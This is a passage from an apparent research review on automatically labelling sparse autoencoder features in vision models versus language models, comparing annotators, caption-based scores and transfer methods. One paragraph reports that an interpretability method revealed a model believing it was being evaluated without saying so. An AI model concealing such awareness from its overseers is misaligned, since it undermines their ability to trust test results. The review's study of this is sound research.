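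The model did about as well as another annotator in four of the five. It failed on the last because it used a looser standard than the annotators for what counts as a baseball bat. Annotators no longer recognised a bat in 114 stick-like objects, but the model labelled 53 of them as clear bats. As a result, one intervention had a success rate of 37.5% based on the model's answers and 87.5% based on the annotators'.

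In the experiments with a single annotator, agreement ranged from 99.7% on whether a cat was absent to 63% on what had happened to a reflection. The model's object counts matched the annotator's exactly 72% of the time and were within one object 96% of the time.

These figures support using a model to answer clear questions about what a picture contains. They are weak evidence about labelling, because the model was given the question, the possible answers and the image for comparison. An annotator given a page of nine photographs has to work out what to ask. Mazur and colleagues found the features they studied by looking through about 2,000 themselves and judging them by their strongest examples.

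People were much more consistent than the model in deciding whether a stick is still a bat, which is similar to deciding whether a feature for "bat" should include sticks.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) uses a test that a vague label is less likely to pass. One copy of a medical vision-language model writes a description of a feature, and a second copy has to pick that description out of five. However, both copies see the same images. If the other four descriptions are about different body parts, a label that only names the right part could still be picked.

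### Which parts of the work can people hand over?

Models can write first drafts of labels, but people should treat them as guesses. Ferrando and colleagues found that labels written from top images scored better on most measures when steering had independently produced a similar label. A team with 6,600 features could therefore provisionally accept the drafts on which two such methods agree and send the rest to people. People should also check a random sample of the agreements, because both methods can make the same mistake.

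Models can also do much of the rating that makes thorough tests expensive, such as judging whether each of many images contains dogs, graffiti or water. Crowd workers often get such answers wrong, so a model doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. The bat example shows why researchers should first compare the model with careful people on each type of question, because a model that recognises cats very well may still be unreliable on reflections.

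Automatic scores seem good enough to compare labelling methods. When Oikarinen and colleagues scored the five methods with SigLIP alone, the ranking for the vision transformer matched the one crowd workers later produced, even with the same prior for every image. On ResNet-50, Linear Explanations also came first in both rankings, but the order below it differed. These results don't justify using the same scores to accept or reject individual labels, because averages over 100 neurons hide many mistakes about single neurons.

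For now, people should decide when a feature has no meaning. Lanza and colleagues' labeller gave no visual label to most of the 5,000 features it was run on, and nobody checked how many of the unlabelled ones had a pattern that a person would have found. The Yonsei annotators needed cropped patches or considerable effort to find some patterns.

Cropping does not help every automatic method. Zaigrajew and colleagues blame it for Describe-and-Dissect labels such as "various perched creatures", and doubt that it works even in lower layers. Describe-and-Dissect gives a captioning model isolated crops, whereas the Yonsei annotators could compare each crop with the whole image. Giving a current vision-language model the full Yonsei display, with patches, images and class names, would show how much of the problem comes from the display and how much from the model.

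## Why is automatic labelling harder for vision than for language models?

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* calls automatic labelling "considerably more challenging" for vision models than for language models. The researchers seem to base this judgement on their experience of labelling features by hand, since they did not run an automatic labeller on both kinds of model. They give three reasons why vision models are harder to interpret, only one of which is mainly about labels.

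### Words, patches and tasks

Many visual features are hard to label because the pattern is hard to describe in words, even when a page of top patches makes it obvious.

The researchers also point to the number of patches in an image. This number matters mainly for tracing how features affect one another, which isn't necessary for writing labels. Measuring how one feature contributes to another may require considering every pair of positions where the two could fire. A sentence of 15 tokens has at most 225 such pairs, while an image with 196 patches and a class token has 38,809. The Yonsei researchers avoided comparing every pair by averaging each feature over the whole image, which made the calculation about 200 times faster.

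Their remaining reason is that vision models lack predefined tasks. Researchers who study language models can pick a narrow task, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and look for the features behind it. An image classifier has no such narrow task. It might recognise one freight car by its wheels and another by its graffiti, so an explanation averaged over the whole class could fit neither photograph. This is again a problem for tracing, although narrow tasks help a little with labelling. Two sentences that differ only in the verb provide a ready test of a label about agreement, but photographs rarely come in such pairs.

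### From patch to word

A feature in a language model fires on words, and its label is also written in words. An automatic labeller is given passages with the active words marked, and these passages often already contain the right label. If a feature fires on "cats", "kitten" and "tabby", the labeller only has to find a term that covers all three.

A vision feature fires on patches. The labeller has to find the region that matters, see the pattern in it and then choose words for that pattern. The table follows two of the Yonsei features through these steps, the L-shaped corner from layer 0 and the Granny Smith feature from layer 9:

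| Step | L-shaped corner | Granny Smith apple |
|---|---|---|
| Find the region | One patch out of 196, easily lost in a whole photograph | The apple, which is usually the main object |
| See the pattern | Two edges that meet, whatever their colour or material | A green apple, and whatever sets this variety apart |
| Put it into words | "L-shaped corner", ideally with the condition that it fits inside one patch | "Granny Smith", if the labeller knows the variety |

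A mistake at any of the three steps can make the label wrong. If a labeller got each step right 80% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all three right for only about 51% of features.

Photographs also support more possible labels for a feature than sentences do. A writer has to choose between "poodle", "dog" and "animal", so if a language feature fires on "dog" but never on "poodle", a labeller can tell how general it is. A photograph of a poodle shows a poodle, a dog, an animal and curly fur at once. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats this ambiguity as a main obstacle to labelling vision features. Its example is a "dog" feature, which might stand for dogs in general, one breed or something the dogs are doing.

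### Finding the active region

Dividing a photograph into pieces helps a labeller find the part a feature responds to only if the pieces are small enough. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* used a 4-by-4 grid for captions. Each square of a 224-pixel image is then 56 pixels wide and covers about 12 patches of the usual size, so if a feature fires on one patch, that patch is about a twelfth of the area the caption describes. The paper suggests replacing the grid with irregular regions that follow the contents of the scene.

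Even when an object is large, the most active patch may lie outside it. Kravets and colleagues connected several vision models to a language model and checked whether the patch that most strongly activated a concept such as "cat" was inside the box that people had drawn around the cat. With the language model Gemma 2 2B, it was inside the box 93% of the time for DINOv2 and 20% of the time for CLIP. If the boxes covered a fifth of the average image, a patch chosen at random would do as well as CLIP.

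These figures reflect both the vision model and the language model. CLIP did better with larger language models, but still much worse than DINOv2. The figures suggest that a crop of the most active patch could often show the labeller a piece of background.

Heatmaps should help with this step, and the early gain of about 0.2 in F1 score reported in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* suggests that they do. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026) reports the gain in the same words, and the two papers share authors, so this is probably a single result. In both studies, GPT-4o-mini labelled each feature from up to five images with their accompanying text, then used the label to decide which of several new examples matched it.

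The gain is weak evidence about vision features like the Yonsei team's. The heatmaps showed where certain attention heads attended, which may differ from where the feature fired. GPT-4o-mini also received heatmaps during the test, which may have made the test easier without improving the labels.

The features came from the language half of a vision-language model. The examples Naghashyar and colleagues show concern spatial relations, such as one object facing another, which the accompanying text often named. They kept only features that still fired when a neutral question replaced the original one, so the features were not just responding to particular words. But for a different model, *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* reports that replacing the photograph with a plain grey image lowered the activation of spatial features by only 8%. The text may therefore have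 contained much of what the labeller needed.

Language models have this problem too, because attention mixes information between words just as it does between patches. The word where a feature fires may not be the one that caused it to fire, but the labeller can at least read the rest of the passage.

### Seeing the pattern

Automatic labelling is harder for vision models because the labelling model processes images through its own vision system, which may not detect the pattern that activates a feature. When one language model labels another's features, both receive the same text.

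Many labelling methods rely on CLIP or a similar model, which learns from captions that rarely mention the angle of an edge or the spacing of stripes. The Yonsei researchers argue that these methods miss subtle concepts that CLIP represents poorly. They did not measure how often this happens, but the claim is plausible, and SigLIP was much less useful for choosing test images when it could barely detect the concept.

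It is harder to say how well a current vision-language model would recognise the corner. Mazur and colleagues' comparison with annotators covered things like cats, bats and reflections, so it gives little evidence of whether a model can tell an L-shaped corner from a T-junction. Researchers could test this easily by drawing corners, crossings and junctions at known angles, so that they know every right answer in advance, then shrinking the drawings to the size of a patch and asking a model to sort them.

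Older results may also understate what is now possible. The captions in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* came from LLaVA 1.5, which dates from 2023, and GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024. Vision-language models have improved a great deal since then.

### Finding the words

A fixed list of object names works much better for the Granny Smith feature than for the corner feature. Captions allow any wording, but they lose information about the image. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* describes captioning as a possible form of "lossy compression". A caption for the corner patch might read "dark wooden frame against a white wall", which leaves out the corner that the feature responds to. The language model that writes the label isn't given the image, so it can't recover what the caption omitted.

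The researchers counted the most common words in their labels and found that most were rather generic. They expect this to hurt the predictions too, since a vague label gives the second model little information. The instructions may be part of the cause, because they asked the captioner to describe only textures, shapes and colours. Such captions would suit a texture feature, but they might describe a Granny Smith apple as "smooth, round and green". Generic labels are therefore weak evidence that the features are hard to describe.

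Errors also build up along the chain from captioner to labeller to predictor. A low score alone doesn't show whether the feature has no clear meaning or one of the three models performed badly.

In the middle layers, the obstacle can be noticing a pattern rather than finding words for it. "Vanishing point" and "the space between two objects" are good names, but the Yonsei researchers had to work to notice the patterns. An automatic labeller would probably describe the objects on either side of the gap, because captions are mostly about objects. With a curve feature, anyone can see the curve, but few people would think to give its angle. Better vision might solve the problem of noticing patterns, while curve features might need only an instruction to report angles in degrees.

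Both remedies may fail for some features, such as a texture that people recognise at once but can describe only by comparison. It is unclear how common such features are. Published examples are a poor guide because researchers tend to show the features they managed to name, such as the ripples, V shapes, hands and watermarks in the Yonsei appendix.

### Is labelling solved for language models?

Language features are hard to label too. McCann found that most of the features in one hand-labelled collection shared their label with another feature, and the experts in Kim and colleagues' study disagreed about which descriptions were good enough. The trouble with middle layers is not limited to vision either, since the Yonsei researchers note that others have seen something similar in language models.

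Language models have also seen recent progress on a different task, describing activations in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One copy turns a vector from inside the original model into a written description, and the other turns the description back into a vector. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt vector is close to the original. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method helped reveal cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so.

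The reward doesn't directly require a description to be true or even readable, so the researchers checked their findings with independent methods. A description also covers one vector at one moment, whereas a feature label has to hold for every input, so success at describing vectors doesn't show that anyone has solved feature labelling.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted away from its long-term aim of fully decomposing models into interpretable parts. Translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable, and some of Anthropic's monitors already use it. But the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

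This approach gives language models an advantage. The describer starts as a copy of the model it describes, so it can already use that model's internal vectors and write. The supervised ViT can use its own vectors but cannot write. Researchers would have to attach a language model and train it to read the ViT's activity, which would again require translating from images to words.

Vision has an advantage over language for simple features such as curves, because researchers can test them with drawings that vary smoothly in angle. Test sentences are even easier to produce, but few properties of text vary as smoothly.

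### Comparing the scores

Vision seems to score better than text in the only side-by-side numbers. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* lists its simulation score next to results from two earlier studies, one on text (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) and one on models trained on protein sequences (Gujral and colleagues, 2025).

| What the model takes in | Models that wrote and tested the labels | Average score |
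|---|---|---|
| Photographs of birds | Gemma 4 12B | 0.35 |
| Text | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | about 0.15 |
| Proteins, described as a whole | Claude 3.5 | about 0.66 |
| Proteins, described by amino acid | Claude 3.5 | about 0.63 |

The table's scores are much better for proteins than for text, probably because each team set up its experiment differently rather than because proteins are far easier to put into words.

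The bird result comes from one kind of SAE on one dataset. With the same kind of SAE and the same vision model, the score was about 0.28 on a set of ImageNet photographs and 0.20 on another dataset. Of the 27 combinations the researchers tried, 19 scored above 0.15. The eight that scored below 0.15 all used TopK SAEs. A different choice of SAE could therefore have reversed the comparison with text.

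The SAE behind the bird result also kept about half of its features active at once, so a typical feature fired on about half of all patches, whereas people usually want to label features that are rarely active. The number of features also differed, with 100 for the birds and 150 for the text. The vision score compares one value for each large square of the image, which may be easier to predict than a separate value for every token.

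The table rules out the claim that caption-based labels for vision features carry almost no information, but it doesn't show whether automatic labelling is harder for vision than for language models.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair comparison of vision and language models would use the same labeller and SAE design for both, with features that fire about equally often and come from similar depths. The labeller would see the same number of examples for both, and the test would include inputs from the whole range of activations. Researchers should also choose the features at random, because hand-picked ones could make labelling look easy for either model.

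The test needs people as well as models, because automation is harder for vision only if models fall further behind people on vision features than on text features. If people and models both fail to label a vision feature, the feature itself is hard to label. In the small experiment on branches and water, the model predicted activations better than the average participant did. But both features have everyday names, and a model should do well on features of that kind.

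An even better comparison would use the same features for text and images. Some features inside vision-language models fire both on the word "cat" and on pictures of cats. Researchers could show one copy of a labeller only the passages and another only the pictures, then test both labels on new passages and new pictures. Any difference in the results would come from the examples rather than the features. This design would leave out features for corners and textures, which may have no counterpart in text, so it would probably underestimate the difficulty of labelling vision features.

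### Using pictures as labels

Labelling a feature with images avoids having to describe it in words. The Yonsei researchers already do this for many features and call for better methods based on visual demonstrations.

Labels made of image patches are awkward to use in large numbers. Nobody can search 6,600 sets of patches for "wheel", and it is hard to write an explanation in which one set of patches leads to another. The patches also don't show how general the feature is.

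A program that measures visual similarity could use the pictures to make a prediction, much as DreamSim did in the two-image choice task. The label would then depend on what the program treats as similar. Another option is to add near misses, images that look like the examples but don't activate the feature. A straight-haired dog among the near misses would show that the label "dog" is too broad.

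### Showing the images to the labeller

According to the paper that introduced the caption-based score, the latest vision-language models should be able to write labels and predict activations directly from images, without captions. Several labelling methods from 2026 already produce labels this way. The labeller can then compare the images directly and detect a shared detail, such as a corner, that separate captions would have left out.

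This removes the loss from captioning, but the labeller still has to identify the relevant part of each image and give its answer in words. Predicting activations from images would also make the score harder to interpret, because a model given the images might match them by general resemblance, as people seem to have done in the choice tasks. Researchers could check for this by giving the model a wrong label and seeing whether its predictions get worse.

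### Borrowing names from a language model

Kravets and colleagues reuse existing feature labels instead of writing new ones for images. Researchers have trained SAEs on several language models and published labels for the SAEs' features. Extending such an SAE to images would normally mean labelling its features again, which the team estimates would take about half a million requests to a language model for Gemma 2 2B alone. Their method, VISTA, trains a vision-language model so that image patches activate the features already labelled.

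The vision model and the language model both stay fixed. Only the projector changes, a matrix that converts each patch's vector into one that the language model can take in. Training minimises the following sum:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l \in M}\lVert \text{SAE}_l(e^l) - e^l \rVert_2^2$$

The first term is the usual penalty for poor answers to questions about the image. In the second, e^l is a patch's vector at layer l of the language model, SAE_l(e^l) is its reconstruction by an SAE trained only on text, and M is the set of layers where the penalty applies. The second term is small when a few features learned from text can rebuild the patch's vector. Without this term, patches came to resemble text only in the late layers of the Gemma models, and they never did in Llama 3.1 8B.

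To test whether the borrowed labels fit, the researchers gave another language model the image and the labels of the three most active features at each layer. A layer passed if at least one label described something visible. With DINOv2 and Gemma 2 2B, the new penalty roughly tripled the pass rate on average. The test is lenient, because one broad label in three is enough, and the label doesn't have to describe the patch where the feature fired.

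Interventions provide better evidence. In 100 photographs, the researchers selected the patches that showed an object and subtracted the direction of the feature named after it. They asked the model to describe the image and scored the description 2 if it left out the object and added nothing false, 1 if it left out the object but included invented details, and 0 if it still mentioned the object. With DINOv2, the average was 1.43, compared with 1.06 for the best method that changed the vision model's own features. Without the extra training penalty, the average was 0.22. Replacing one object with another gave a similar pattern.

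The names therefore mean roughly the same thing for image patches as they do for text. However, about half of the removals introduced false details. In one example, removing a cat from a couch led the model to describe a person sitting there.

VISTA can name some things that top images would hardly reveal. Danger, for example, has no fixed appearance, but adding the direction for "danger" to the patches showing a dog changed the model's answer about whether the dog was safe to approach. VISTA is weakest on things that are hard to put into words. The researchers acknowledge that it covers only concepts for which the language model has features, and that rare concepts may activate broader, less precise features. It probably also repeats any mistakes in the published labels.

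The method also can't label the features inside a vision model, because it names only what the vision model passes to the language model. The L-shaped corner feature is in the first layer of a classifier with no language model attached, so someone or something would still have to look at the patches to label it.
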